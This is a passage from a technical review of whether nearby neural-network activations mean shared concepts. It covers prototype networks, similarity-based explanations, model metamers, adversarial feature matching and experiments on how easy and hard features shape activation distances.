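With two prototypes and shares of (0.9, 0.1) in both copies, this loss is 0.20. If the second copy has shares of (0.1, 0.9) instead, the loss rises to 1.71. It is therefore lowest when both copies are assigned entirely to the same prototype. Another loss keeps all the prototypes in use, since the network could otherwise assign every patch to a single one. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) points out that a large share for one prototype leaves little for the rest. Distances don't have this constraint, because a patch can be close to several prototypes at once.

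Nauta and colleagues measured how consistent the prototypes are using bird photographs in which people had marked parts such as eyes and wings. For each prototype, they took the ten best-matching patches and calculated the fraction that contained the same part. This fraction, called purity, averaged 0.46 for ProtoPNet and 0.65 for PIP-Net on test photographs when both used a ResNet. With ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, PIP-Net reached 0.93.

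The first comparison is fairer and shows a moderate improvement. ProtoPNet's score is also the best direct evidence on Chen and colleagues' claim, since it means that fewer than half of a typical prototype's best matches showed the same part. The measure is somewhat strict, because it penalizes a prototype that consistently matches bright blue feathers if they appear on both wings and heads.

The altered copies alone do not explain PIP-Net's advantage. After training on them but before learning the species, the ResNet version had a purity of 0.29, lower than ProtoPNet's. We also can't tell from purity on ordinary photographs how PIP-Net would respond to the hidden changes that Hoffmann and colleagues made.

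*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a way to repair inconsistent prototypes. The method checks whether the patches that a prototype matches form separate groups, based on their representations, and if so splits the prototype by group. It could therefore fail to separate concepts that the network represents in nearly the same way.

#### Asking people about prototypes

Human judgements of prototypes have been less favourable than the original examples suggested. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people considered only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes fully useful for identifying the class. The figure was 20% for ProtoTree, a related method that arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The participants judged the prototypes themselves, so the study did not measure how often a prototype resembled the part it matched.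 The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives an example of a poor match, in which ProtoTree assigned similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to parts of birds that look quite different. It describes the difference between computed and human similarity as unresolved.

The way an explanation displays a match can also hide that the match is poor. ProtoPNet draws a rectangle around the positions with the highest scores. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) found cases where those positions were in the background but the rectangle also enclosed part of the subject. In their own experiments with people, they outlined only the area with high scores.

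*Engram Memory Network* (2026) evaluates a newer prototype method without human judges because a large enough study was not feasible. Instead, it compares each photograph with its prototype using LPIPS and DISTS, two of the metrics from the research on image patches. The new method scored 17.06% better than the best earlier one, on average over five image collections. For comparing different photographs, DISTS is a reasonable substitute for human judges, but LPIPS is a weaker one.

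### Choosing whole training examples

For an ordinary classifier, a researcher can search the training set for the example most similar to a new input. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 measures for this purpose on images, texts and tables of data. They used three tests, each a minimum requirement:

- **Randomised network.** The researchers rank the training examples by similarity to an input, once with the trained network and once with random weights. If the rankings are nearly the same, the measure does not depend on what the network has learned, and it fails.
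- **Same class.** The most similar training example should belong to the class that the network predicts. Otherwise, the explanation amounts to "this is a cat because it resembles this dog".
- **Same subclass.** The researchers randomly merge the original classes into two, so that one might contain cats and lorries. They train a network to distinguish only these two and check whether the most similar example comes from the same original class.

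The table shows the main results. The last two columns give the average fraction of inputs that passed.

| Measure | Randomised network | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Euclidean distance, all hidden layers | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| cosine similarity, last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
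| cosine similarity, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| dot product, last hidden layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| cosine similarity of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer passed the first test and did fairly well on the second, though the nearest example belonged to the wrong class for 12% of inputs. On subclasses, it did no better than distance between the raw inputs. We would expect this if training enlarges the differences between the two merged classes but not those within them. Including the earlier layers helped with subclasses, but the distance then depended too little on training. On two of the datasets, the rankings from the trained and random networks had a correlation above 0.7.

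#### Why gradients did best

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. An example's gradient lists how quickly the network's error on that example changes with each weight. Two examples are similar by this measure if the same small changes to the weights would reduce the error on both.

In a classifier with a single layer, this similarity is a product of two cosines:

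$$\cos(r,r')\cdot\cos(x,x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs, and $r$ and $r'$ are their predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are three classes, and the network gives $x$, an example of class 1, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then $r$ is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). If $x'$ is another example of class 1, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, $\cos(r,r')$ is 0.96. If $x'$ is an example of class 2, with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the cosine is −0.72.

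Unlike the distance between activations, the measure uses the labels of the training examples directly, so its near-perfect score for classes follows partly from how it is defined. The subclass result is more informative, because the networks never received subclass labels and $\cos(r,r')$ alone performed at about chance level on that test.

Dot products failed mainly because they favour long vectors. A few training examples with exceptionally large gradients were the best match for many inputs, regardless of the inputs' class. Influence functions, a popular way to estimate how much a training example affected a prediction, had the same problem and passed the same-class test for only 37% of inputs.

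### Grouping by active neurons

Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, ignore how strongly each neuron responds and compare only which neurons are active. In the networks they studied, a neuron is active if its output is above zero. Let $c_j(x)$ be 1 if neuron $j$ is active for input $x$ and 0 otherwise. The configuration distance counts the neurons whose state differs:

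$$d_C(x,y)=\sum_j\lvert c_j(x)-c_j(y)\rvert$$

Suppose three images produce the activations (5, 0, 2, 0), (1, 0, 9, 0) and (4, 1, 0, 0). The first image is much closer to the third (2.4) than to the second (8.1) in Euclidean distance, but the first image's configuration distance is 0 from the second and 2 from the third.

The configuration distance is used because a network of this type applies the same linear calculation to all inputs with the same active neurons. Inputs that differ in many active neurons go through different calculations even if their activation vectors are close. The configuration distance also stays the same when a neuron is rescaled without changing the network's behaviour, whereas the Euclidean distance changes.

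In one example from the 12th layer of VGG19, Chang and colleagues compared a photograph labelled "oboe" with another oboe photograph and one of an aircraft carrier. The aircraft carrier was nearer to the first photograph by Euclidean distance, but the other oboe was nearer by configuration distance. A group built from the first photograph also included images labelled "stage" and "cocktail shaker". Chang and colleagues describe the shared concept as "a person with a stick".

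They chose these three images to illustrate the method, so the example shows only that such errors occur. In another example, the four images nearest to a photograph of a stage by Euclidean distance were of an oboe, a spider web, a dishrag and a worm fence. Cosine similarity gave two oboes, a stage and a prayer rug, and configuration distance gave three stages and an oboe.

Differences in vector length may explain why cosine similarity did better than Euclidean distance. If an image's vector has length 10, a related image with the same length and a cosine of 0.4 is 11.0 away, while an unrelated image with length 3 and a cosine of 0.1 is 10.1 away. Images that activate a layer weakly can therefore be near many others. Neither cosine similarity nor configuration distance changes when all of an image's activations are multiplied by the same positive number.

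#### Finding breeds without labels

To turn neighbours into a group, Chang and colleagues take the 5 to 10 images nearest to a chosen image. They select 9 to 15 neurons that have the same state in all of these images but usually a different state in the rest of the training set. The group consists of every image in which the selected neurons have those states. Selecting neurons matters because the configuration distance weights all neurons equally, so a concept that affects only a few neurons contributes little to the distance.

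The method was tested on networks trained only to distinguish cats from dogs. For each of 50 random photographs, every method compared formed a group of the same size. The test measured what fraction of each group belonged to the same breed as the animal in the photograph.

| Fraction of the same breed | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearest by Euclidean distance | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.275 |
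| nearest by cosine similarity | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.283 |
| nearest by configuration distance | 0.303 | 0.328 | 0.329 |
| Euclidean distance, then selected neurons | 0.241 | 0.252 | 0.303 |
| cosine similarity, then selected neurons | 0.309 | 0.307 | 0.346 |
| configuration distance, then selected neurons | 0.351 | 0.408 | 0.346 |

With 37 breeds, random groups would score about 0.03, so Euclidean distance found some of the structure. Configuration distance did better in all three networks, but only slightly in MobileNetV2, where it did no better than cosine similarity once both used selected neurons. Selecting neurons also improved the groups that started from Euclidean distance, which suggests that the layer encoded breed more clearly than the distance over all neurons showed.

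Even the best groups consisted mostly of images of other breeds. Some of those images may share a different concept with the chosen animal, such as pose or coat colour, but this test would still count them as errors.

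## Images with matching activations and different content

The third condition in the introduction is that inputs with nearby activations share the features. Ordinary photographs seldom test this condition, so researchers construct counterexamples. These are images whose activations match those of a target image, but in which people see something else or nothing recognizable. Such images are easy to construct for most standard image classifiers.

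### Matching a target's activations

The method resembles training, but it changes the image and leaves the network's weights alone:

1. Record the target's activation vector in the chosen layer.
2. Start from a different photograph or from random noise.
3. Calculate how the distance to the target's vector would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance.
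5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the distance stops falling.

With $x_t$ for the image after $t$ rounds, $x^*$ for the target and $\eta$ for the size of the step, each round computes

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,\nabla_x\lVert a(x_t)-a(x^*)\rVert^2$$

Some different images must share a vector in the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, because there are more possible images than vectors. An input consists of 154,587 colour values, so at 8 bits each there are $2^{1{,}236{,}696}$ possible images. The last hidden layer has 4,096 neurons, which at 32 bits each can produce at most $2^{131{,}072}$ vectors. A single neuron can also give the same output for different inputs. For example, a neuron that adds two pixels gives 4 for brightnesses of 1 and 3 and for 2 and 2, and a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero gives 0 for both −1 and −5. If two images have the same vector in one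 layer, any later layer that depends only on that vector gives the same output for both.

A layer can discard information and still represent concepts well. For example, a layer that gave every photograph of a dog the same vector would discard the dog's pose, as expected under the hierarchical-features assumption. The loss is a problem when images of different concepts share a vector.

*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) proves that preprocessing can turn visibly different images, with different correct answers, into identical inputs for a model that takes images and text.

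### A photograph with another photograph's activations

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered one photograph so that its activations closely matched those of an unrelated one. They changed each colour value by at most 10 steps out of 255, which people hardly notice. In one example, an altered photograph of a car still looked like the same car, but its activations were almost identical to those of a photograph of a dog. Hoffmann and colleagues later used small changes of this kind to alter prototype matches.

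Most of the measurements come from CaffeNet's last hidden layer, which corresponds to the layer Krizhevsky and colleagues used in 2012 to find similar images. The table gives the Euclidean distance from the altered source to the guide, as a fraction of the distance before the change. The last row is for a network with random weights.

| Largest change to a colour value | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
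| second convolutional layer | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| last hidden layer | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| last hidden layer, untrained | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

With a limit of 10, the changes removed 88% of the distance in the last hidden layer but only 34% in the second convolutional layer. The last hidden layer, which researchers usually choose for comparing concepts, was therefore much easier to manipulate than an early one. The untrained network was just as easy to manipulate, which suggests that the architecture is at least partly responsible for the weakness.

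The same distance can mean different things in crowded and empty regions of the activation space, so Sabour and colleagues also compared nearest neighbours for 100 pairs of photographs. In CaffeNet, the altered source image and the guide image had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs and shared at least two of them in 95%. In GoogLeNet, the figures were 87% and 100%.

They then ranked all the images in the guide's class by their average distance to their three nearest neighbours. The ranks of the altered source and the guide differed by a median of 6 percentile points in CaffeNet and 2 in GoogLeNet, so the two usually lay in about equally crowded regions. In two further tests, the altered images' vectors looked typical of the natural images around the guide. A researcher who saw only the activations would have little reason to suspect that an image had been altered, and an explanation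 by nearest examples would show dogs for the photograph of the car.

The method often needed visible changes for low-resolution pictures and handwritten characters, and it frequently failed in the last hidden layer of a CaffeNet further trained on photographic styles. The matches were also largely specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

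### Changes that classifiers ignore

The network is too sensitive to the alteration, because a trivial change to the car image moved the activations a long way. It is also too insensitive to the difference between the altered car and the dog, because their activations are nearly the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues concentrated on the insensitivity, which they call excessive invariance.

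To see what a classifier ignores, they built one that discards nothing. Its final vector has as many numbers as the input image, so the whole network can run backwards from the vector to the image. The first numbers, $z_s$, are the scores for the labels, and the network does not use the rest, $z_n$, to choose a label. Writing $F$ for the network, they took the scores from one image and the unused numbers from another, and computed

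$$x'=F^{-1}(z_s,\tilde z_n)$$

The new image looked like the image that had supplied the unused numbers, but its scores exactly matched those of the other image. On ImageNet, a picture's content could therefore change completely while all 1,000 scores stayed the same. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the result. A gradient-based search also found approximate matches in an ordinary ResNet-152.

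These matches are in the scores, not in an earlier hidden layer. In the invertible network, the two images still have different full final vectors, because the numbers not used as scores differ. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using distances between scores to compare content, but weaker evidence about earlier layers.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards correct labels and nothing else. The information that an image $x$ contains about its label $y$ splits into two parts:

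$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s)$$

Training increases the first part. If one clue determines the label, the first part reaches its maximum, and using other clues can't raise it further, even clues people find decisive.

The researchers tested this with handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single added pixel revealed the digit. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture. The networks made almost no errors in training. For the test, the researchers removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random.

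| Errors in the test (%) | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| invertible network | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| invertible network with the remedy | 34.7 | 60.0 |

Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, so the ResNet had learned almost nothing about the digits' shapes when the texture gave the answer. In such a network, a 3 and an 8 on the same texture would probably be close together. The remedy adds a second classifier, trained to predict the digit from the unused numbers, and trains the network to prevent accurate predictions, which pushes information about the digit into the scores. This reduced the errors considerably, but many remained.

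### Model metamers

In vision research, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same, such as two mixtures of light that people see as the same yellow. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed model metamers, which are images or sounds whose activations in one layer of a network nearly match those of a natural image or sound. They then asked people what they saw or heard.

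The search started from random noise, not from a photograph of something else, so nothing in the procedure deliberately made the result look different from the target. With $A$ for the target's activations and $A'$ for the metamer's, it minimised

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

over 24,000 steps. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. By three measures, its activations had to match the target's better than chance, which they judged from a million random pairs of natural images or sounds. The network also had to give both the same label. The correlation between matched activations was typically close to 1.

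#### What people recognised

The experiment used metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, chairs and knives. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then chose a category. They identified at least about 89% of the photographs, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

The first experiments tested ten networks, five of them trained on datasets larger than ImageNet. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. Participants' recognition accuracy fell with depth in all ten networks and was near chance for the deepest layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The participants' mistakes showed no reliable pattern, so they were not consistently seeing some other object.

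The researchers also tested two networks that recognise spoken words. Both receive a representation of sound modelled on the inner ear. Participants heard two-second clips and identified the word in the middle from 793 possibilities. Recognition again fell markedly for metamers from the late layers, which sounded like noise.

Several changes to the image networks did not solve the problem:

- Four networks that had learned without labels gave similar results, although some of their metamers were easier to recognise in the middle layers.
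- Training on repainted pictures, which Geirhos and colleagues had used to reduce the reliance on texture, made no difference to recognition.
- A preference for smooth images during the search helped somewhat, but recognition stayed far below that of photographs.

The results show that two images can be very close in a late layer without sharing a concept. They also make it unlikely that texture bias is the only cause, since a network that relies more on shape can still produce matching activations for a photograph and noise.

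#### Whether other networks recognised them

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks generally could not recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of image networks and 144 layers of sound networks, the metamers that other networks recognised tended to be the ones people recognised. Most of the mismatch between networks and people therefore comes from features specific to individual networks, rather than from something that all networks share and people lack.

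People might have similar quirks. Nobody can check this directly, because the search requires all the activations and their gradients, which we can't get from a brain. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the quirks, so a system can recognise objects without them.

A network can pass the metamer test and still give a poor measure of concept similarity. A network that copied its input would pass perfectly, because no other image would produce the same activations as the original photograph. But distances between its activations would be distances between pixels, which are only weakly related to content.

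### Robust training

Adversarial training, which made prototype networks harder to fool, minimises the loss $L$ after the worst change to each image of size at most $\varepsilon$, instead of the loss on the original images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for the change. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ResNet-50 networks with and without this training. They altered one photograph to minimise the Euclidean distance between its penultimate-layer activations and those of a second photograph, the target. With the standard network, the result usually still looked like the starting photograph. With the robust network, it resembled the target, even when the search started from noise or the target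 belonged to a class absent from the network's training data.

Engstrom and colleagues repeated the search with a limit on how far the pixels could change. The standard network's activations came close to the target's after small changes. The robust network's activations came close only when the limit was much larger than the pixel changes used in its training. They suggest that, for robust networks, inputs with similar activations may have to be similar in meaning.

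Suppose two photographs are 10 apart in activation space, and a pixel change of size 1 moves the activations by at most 0.5. An altered copy of the first photograph must then differ from it by at least 20 in pixel space before its activations can match those of the second. This rules out hidden changes like those of Sabour and colleagues, but two images that are very different from the start could still have the same activations.

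Feather and colleagues found that images with matching activations, called metamers, can have different content. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every network they tested, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. But many metamers from late layers remained unrecognisable, even when people had only 16 categories to choose from. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31), so robustness itself doesn't seem to be the cause of the improvement.

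Robust training can make a network less sensitive to content. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that robust classifiers were more likely than ordinary ones to keep the same prediction when a small change to an image altered its correct label. If the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ is large enough to turn one digit into another, adversarial training teaches the network to ignore that difference. This result is about predictions rather than activation distances, but if a network has learned to ignore a change, its late-layer activations will probably also change little.

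Engstrom and colleagues mostly used a version of ImageNet simplified to nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds, and judged the resemblance by eye. They report similar results for the full dataset. The loss of accuracy is also a practical obstacle, as it was for prototype networks.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

If most false matches are specific to one network, matching several networks at once should remove many of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching to another network every ten steps of the search. They matched activations at layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network.

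At 80%, metamers for a single network were still unrecognisable. Metamers that matched four convolutional networks together were recognisable, and those that matched three robust convolutional networks also looked natural. Metamers for four ordinary vision transformers were neither natural nor recognisable, while those for four robust ones looked natural but scored low on recognition.

Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks and naturalness with image metrics, so we don't know how people would have judged the metamers. For recognition, other networks are a reasonable substitute for people, given the agreement between the two that Feather and colleagues found. The result for robust transformers is a reason not to judge metamers by how natural they look, since a convincing picture can still show the wrong thing.

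*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tested newer networks with a much simpler search. The search starts from a white image and repeatedly proposes a random new value for one colour of one pixel. It keeps the change if this raises the cosine similarity to a target, and otherwise discards it. After 50,000 proposals, the image is still almost blank, with scattered coloured dots. The method doesn't need the network's weights or gradients.

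For DINOv3, a recent successor to DINO, the target was the average vector of 50 photographs of one ImageNet class. The search changed only 0.61% of the colour values (about 920 of 150,528), yet in 85.8% of cases the dotted image was closer to the target class than to any of the other 999. For OpenCLIP, the target was the vector of a caption such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel", and the success rate was 94.1%.

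The DINOv3 result is more relevant here because it compares images with images. The average cosine similarity to the target was 0.54 for the dotted images and 0.58 for real photographs of the class. For vectors of length 1, these correspond to Euclidean distances of 0.96 and 0.92, compared with 1.44 for the blank image. The dotted images are therefore about as close to the class average as real members of the class are, which is all a search for similar images normally requires, although they are not exact matches, unlike metamers.

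Gupta and colleagues found that images made for one network transferred only weakly to the other. Random dots did not have the effect either, so an almost blank photograph would be very unlikely to match the activations for a spaniel by accident.

### Do constructed images matter for photographs?

A researcher who compares only photographs won't encounter a metamer. Networks that map noise to the same vector as a photograph can still order ordinary photographs much as people do, as DINO did on whole images. Similarly, Feather and colleagues note that models often behave like people on natural images and sounds but very differently on signals generated from the model itself. The constructed images show that nearby activations don't always imply shared content, but they don't measure how often photographs in a particular collection have nearby activations and different content.

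Many uses of the distance involve altered photographs. ACE measures distances between enlarged segments on a grey background, and other methods delete or rearrange parts of an image. These images aren't designed to produce misleading activations, so they are less of a risk than metamers, but good results on whole photographs don't show that the distance is reliable for altered ones.

Natural images can also be close without sharing content. In layer 34 of ResNet-152, for example, some very plain pictures were near almost every other image. *UISearch* (2025) reports a similar problem with screenshots of software. In one version of CLIP, the average cosine similarity between screenshots was 0.96, and visibly different screens had nearly identical vectors. *UISearch* concludes that the remaining differences are noise. The narrow range of similarities doesn't establish this on its own, because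 small differences can still rank the screens correctly, and subtracting the average vector might spread them out. It does show that a similarity of 0.95 means little unless one knows the usual similarity within the collection.

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) searched a large set of web images for pairs on which two networks, CLIP and DINO, disagreed. Some pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in CLIP but below 0.5 in DINO, and others the reverse. CLIP tended to group images that showed the same type of object or contained similar text, while DINO grouped images that looked alike. Neither network is necessarily wrong about such a pair. Checking a second network is a simple way to find images whose similarity depends on the choice of network, but it would miss any false match that both networks share.

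## Networks trained on features known in advance

Nobody can list every feature that a network computes from photographs, so it is hard to check the second condition in the introduction, that high-level features make up most of the distance. Some researchers therefore use synthetic data. They choose which features each input contains, train a network to output several of them, and measure how much each feature contributes to the activations. In these networks, a feature can be decoded perfectly from the activations and still have little effect on the distance between them.

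### From variance to distance

The experiments measure how much of the activations' variance a feature explains, which is also its share of the distance. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the activation vectors of two inputs drawn independently at random, $\mu$ the average vector, and $V$ the total variance, summed over all neurons. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a-a'\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert a'-\mu\rVert^2-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\mu)\cdot(a'-\mu)\big]=2V$$

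The last expectation is zero because the two inputs are independent and deviations from the average themselves average to zero. The average squared distance between two random inputs is therefore twice the total variance.

Suppose a regression predicts the activation vector from one feature alone and explains a fraction $R^2$ of the variance $V$. The predictions and errors are uncorrelated, so the variance splits into $R^2V$ and $(1-R^2)V$, and the average squared distance splits in the same proportion. For example, an independent feature that explains 60% of the variance accounts for 60% of the average squared distance. This holds even if the features' directions are not perpendicular, because the extra terms for overlapping directions average to zero when the features vary independently.

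If a feature has two equally common values and explains a fraction $R^2$ of the variance in the activations, the average squared distance between inputs with different values is $(1+R^2)/(1-R^2)$ times the average between inputs with the same value. When the feature explains 60% of the variance, this ratio is 4, so inputs that differ in the feature are typically twice as far apart as inputs that don't. When it explains 5%, they are only about 5% farther apart.

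### An easy feature and a hard one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list encoded an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract, and the other half encoded a hard feature, which requires combining inputs non-linearly. Some networks learned to report both features, while others learned to predict a single label that depended on the features to varying degrees.

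Hermann and Lampinen compared networks using representational similarity analysis, a method common in neuroscience. They calculated how dissimilar every pair of inputs was in each of two networks, then correlated the two sets of values. The networks that output both features closely resembled those trained with a perfectly reliable easy feature. Someone who looked only at these similarities could easily have missed that the first group also computed the hard feature.

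Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured how much each feature contributes. In their simplest experiment, the easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is whether four other inputs add up to an odd number:

$$f_{\text{easy}}=A,\qquad f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2$$

Changing any one of the four inputs reverses the hard answer, so no single input gives information about it. The remaining inputs are random noise. The total number of inputs is 32 in the main text and 64 in the appendix, with the easy feature copied across four of them. Using only one copy made little difference to the result.

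The network had four hidden layers, with 64 neurons in the last. After training, it identified both features perfectly in new inputs. It computed both answers in the same way, each as a weighted sum of the activations of those 64 neurons. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only around 5%, according to the follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

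The distances in the table are calculated from these shares, assuming the shares are exactly 50% and 5% and the rest of the variance doesn't depend on either feature. A typical distance of 1 is the root mean square distance between two random inputs.

| The two inputs differ in | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| neither feature | 0.67 |
| the hard feature | 0.74 |
| the easy feature | 1.20 |
| both features | 1.24 |

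Two inputs that share the easy feature but differ in the hard one typically have much closer activations than two that share the hard feature but differ in the easy one. The network still relies on both features. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations with and without each feature, then shifted the activations by multiples of that difference in either direction. Shifting them along the easy direction reversed every easy answer without changing any hard ones. A much smaller shift along the hard direction was enough to reverse every hard answer, and easy answers changed only when the shift was extremely large. A small displacement can therefore affect the network's answers as much as a large one.

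A feature can account for a small share of the average distance and still affect which activations are nearest neighbours. If the inputs form tight clusters, even a small gap keeps the clusters apart. Lampinen and colleagues found some evidence of this when they plotted the activations in two dimensions. A plot of the two directions of greatest variance separated the inputs only by the easy feature. A plot made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together, also separated them by the hard feature. But when the network had to report four easy features, the hard one was difficult to see in the t-SNE plot too.

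### What gives a feature a larger share

Easy features have a larger share partly because networks learn them first. The easy feature's share kept growing after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had the larger share.

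The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To check that exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is 1, for example, it can check that at least one is 1 but not both, or it can detect "$X$ without $Y$" and "$Y$ without $X$" separately and combine the results. These methods give the same answer but produce different activations. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much variance all 16 patterns of the four hard inputs explained together. This alone left a large gap, but when the network had also learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared and sometimes slightly reversed.

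Inputs that share a hard feature can differ in everything the network uses to compute it. The patterns 1000 and 0111 both have an odd sum, although they differ in every position. If the layer encodes such patterns strongly, the two inputs' activations may be far apart even though the inputs share the feature.

#### Frequency

In another experiment, each network output two easy features and two hard ones. In each pair, one feature was present in half the inputs and the other in a tenth. The rare features explained less variance than equally difficult common ones, although the network output all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more updates in training, so the network learns them earlier.

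Part of this effect arises simply because a rare feature has a smaller variance. At the same scale, a feature present in a tenth of the inputs contributes 36% as much to the average squared distance as one present in half. Comparing the distances between the average activations with and without each feature would be more informative, since those don't depend directly on how common the feature is.

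#### Position in the output

Lampinen and colleagues also trained encoder-decoder transformers to read a string of letters and report eight of its features in sequence. In the last layer of the decoder, which writes the answers, features reported earlier generally explained more variance. The order had little effect in the encoder, which processes the input. This order is unrelated to the string's contents, so a distance in the decoder can depend on an arbitrary choice by the researcher.

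### Sentences and pictures

The same study also used inputs closer to real data. In one experiment, transformers answered questions about English sentences generated from a simple grammar. Near the output, the identity of a noun explained much more of the variance in the activations than whether it was singular or plural. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the identity has many possible values and the network needs a separate output for each. Two sentences about plural things could therefore be far apart in that layer just because they name different things.

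Sentence structure explained the most variance in the encoder. The contrast was similar for strings of nested brackets. The encoder mainly reflected nesting depth, while the decoder's last layer mainly reflected the type of the first bracket, which is much simpler to find. In these models, a layer nearer the output therefore gave more weight to a superficial feature, the opposite of what we would expect if later layers were simply more abstract.

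For pictures, the networks had to report an object's colour, texture and shape. In the layer that averages over positions, convolutional networks without ResNet-style connections favoured colour, which is visible in a single pixel. ResNets strongly favoured shape, although both kinds of network learned colour first and shape last. Both biases were weaker in the penultimate layer.

The preference for shape also depended on the other objects in the picture. When Lampinen and colleagues added two other objects and reduced each question to two possible answers, ResNets favoured colour and texture. Reducing the number of answers alone weakened the preference for shape but did not reverse it. When the networks also had to output whether the other two objects matched in colour, texture or shape, these comparisons generally explained less variance than the properties of a single object, but the differences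 were very small by the penultimate layer.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, was another exception among the networks for binary inputs. Combined with Adam, a common training algorithm, it slightly favoured the hard feature. This happened only at the end of training, and the easy feature still dominated when the network was already accurate on the hard question. In transformers that classified letter strings, dropout made little difference.

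These experiments count against the idea that high-level features automatically make up most of the distance, but a feature can be hard to compute, such as whether four numbers have an odd sum, without being a high-level concept like "dog". The networks were also small and had to output several independent features at once. An ordinary image classifier outputs one label, and as it approaches neural collapse, that label can account for nearly all of the distance. The results apply more directly to models that have to represent many things about each input than to such classifiers.

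### Comparing networks by their distances

Unequal shares can also make networks that solve the same problem look less similar than networks that solve different problems. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features and compared them using the Euclidean distances between hidden activations for different inputs. By this measure, two networks that both computed odd sums were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave similar results.

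Independently trained models often agree on which inputs are neighbours, as Wolfram and Schein found in language models, and this may be because the models mainly share the features that are easiest to learn. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) also mention a more optimistic possibility, that efficiency and the learning process push different systems towards the same solutions. We can't tell which explanation is right from agreement between models alone.

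They doubt that a different measure would solve the problem. For example, Mahalanobis distance computed from all the inputs gives every direction the same weight, which removes the easy feature's advantage. But if the activations vary in all 64 directions of the penultimate layer, a feature with two values can then account for at most 1/64, or 1.6%, of the average squared distance. The two features together would account for about 3%, and the rest would come from variation that has no effect on the network's answers. Choosing better weights requires knowing which features matter, as when researchers fit the weights to human judgements.

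In an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the correct answer appears only after the result is decrypted. Every intermediate step contains the information needed for the answer, but the encryption is designed to make it unreadable without the key. Distances between these encrypted states would presumably reveal nothing useful. The example shows only that correct answers don't guarantee informative distances. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical constraints of this kind push trained networks towards simpler formats.

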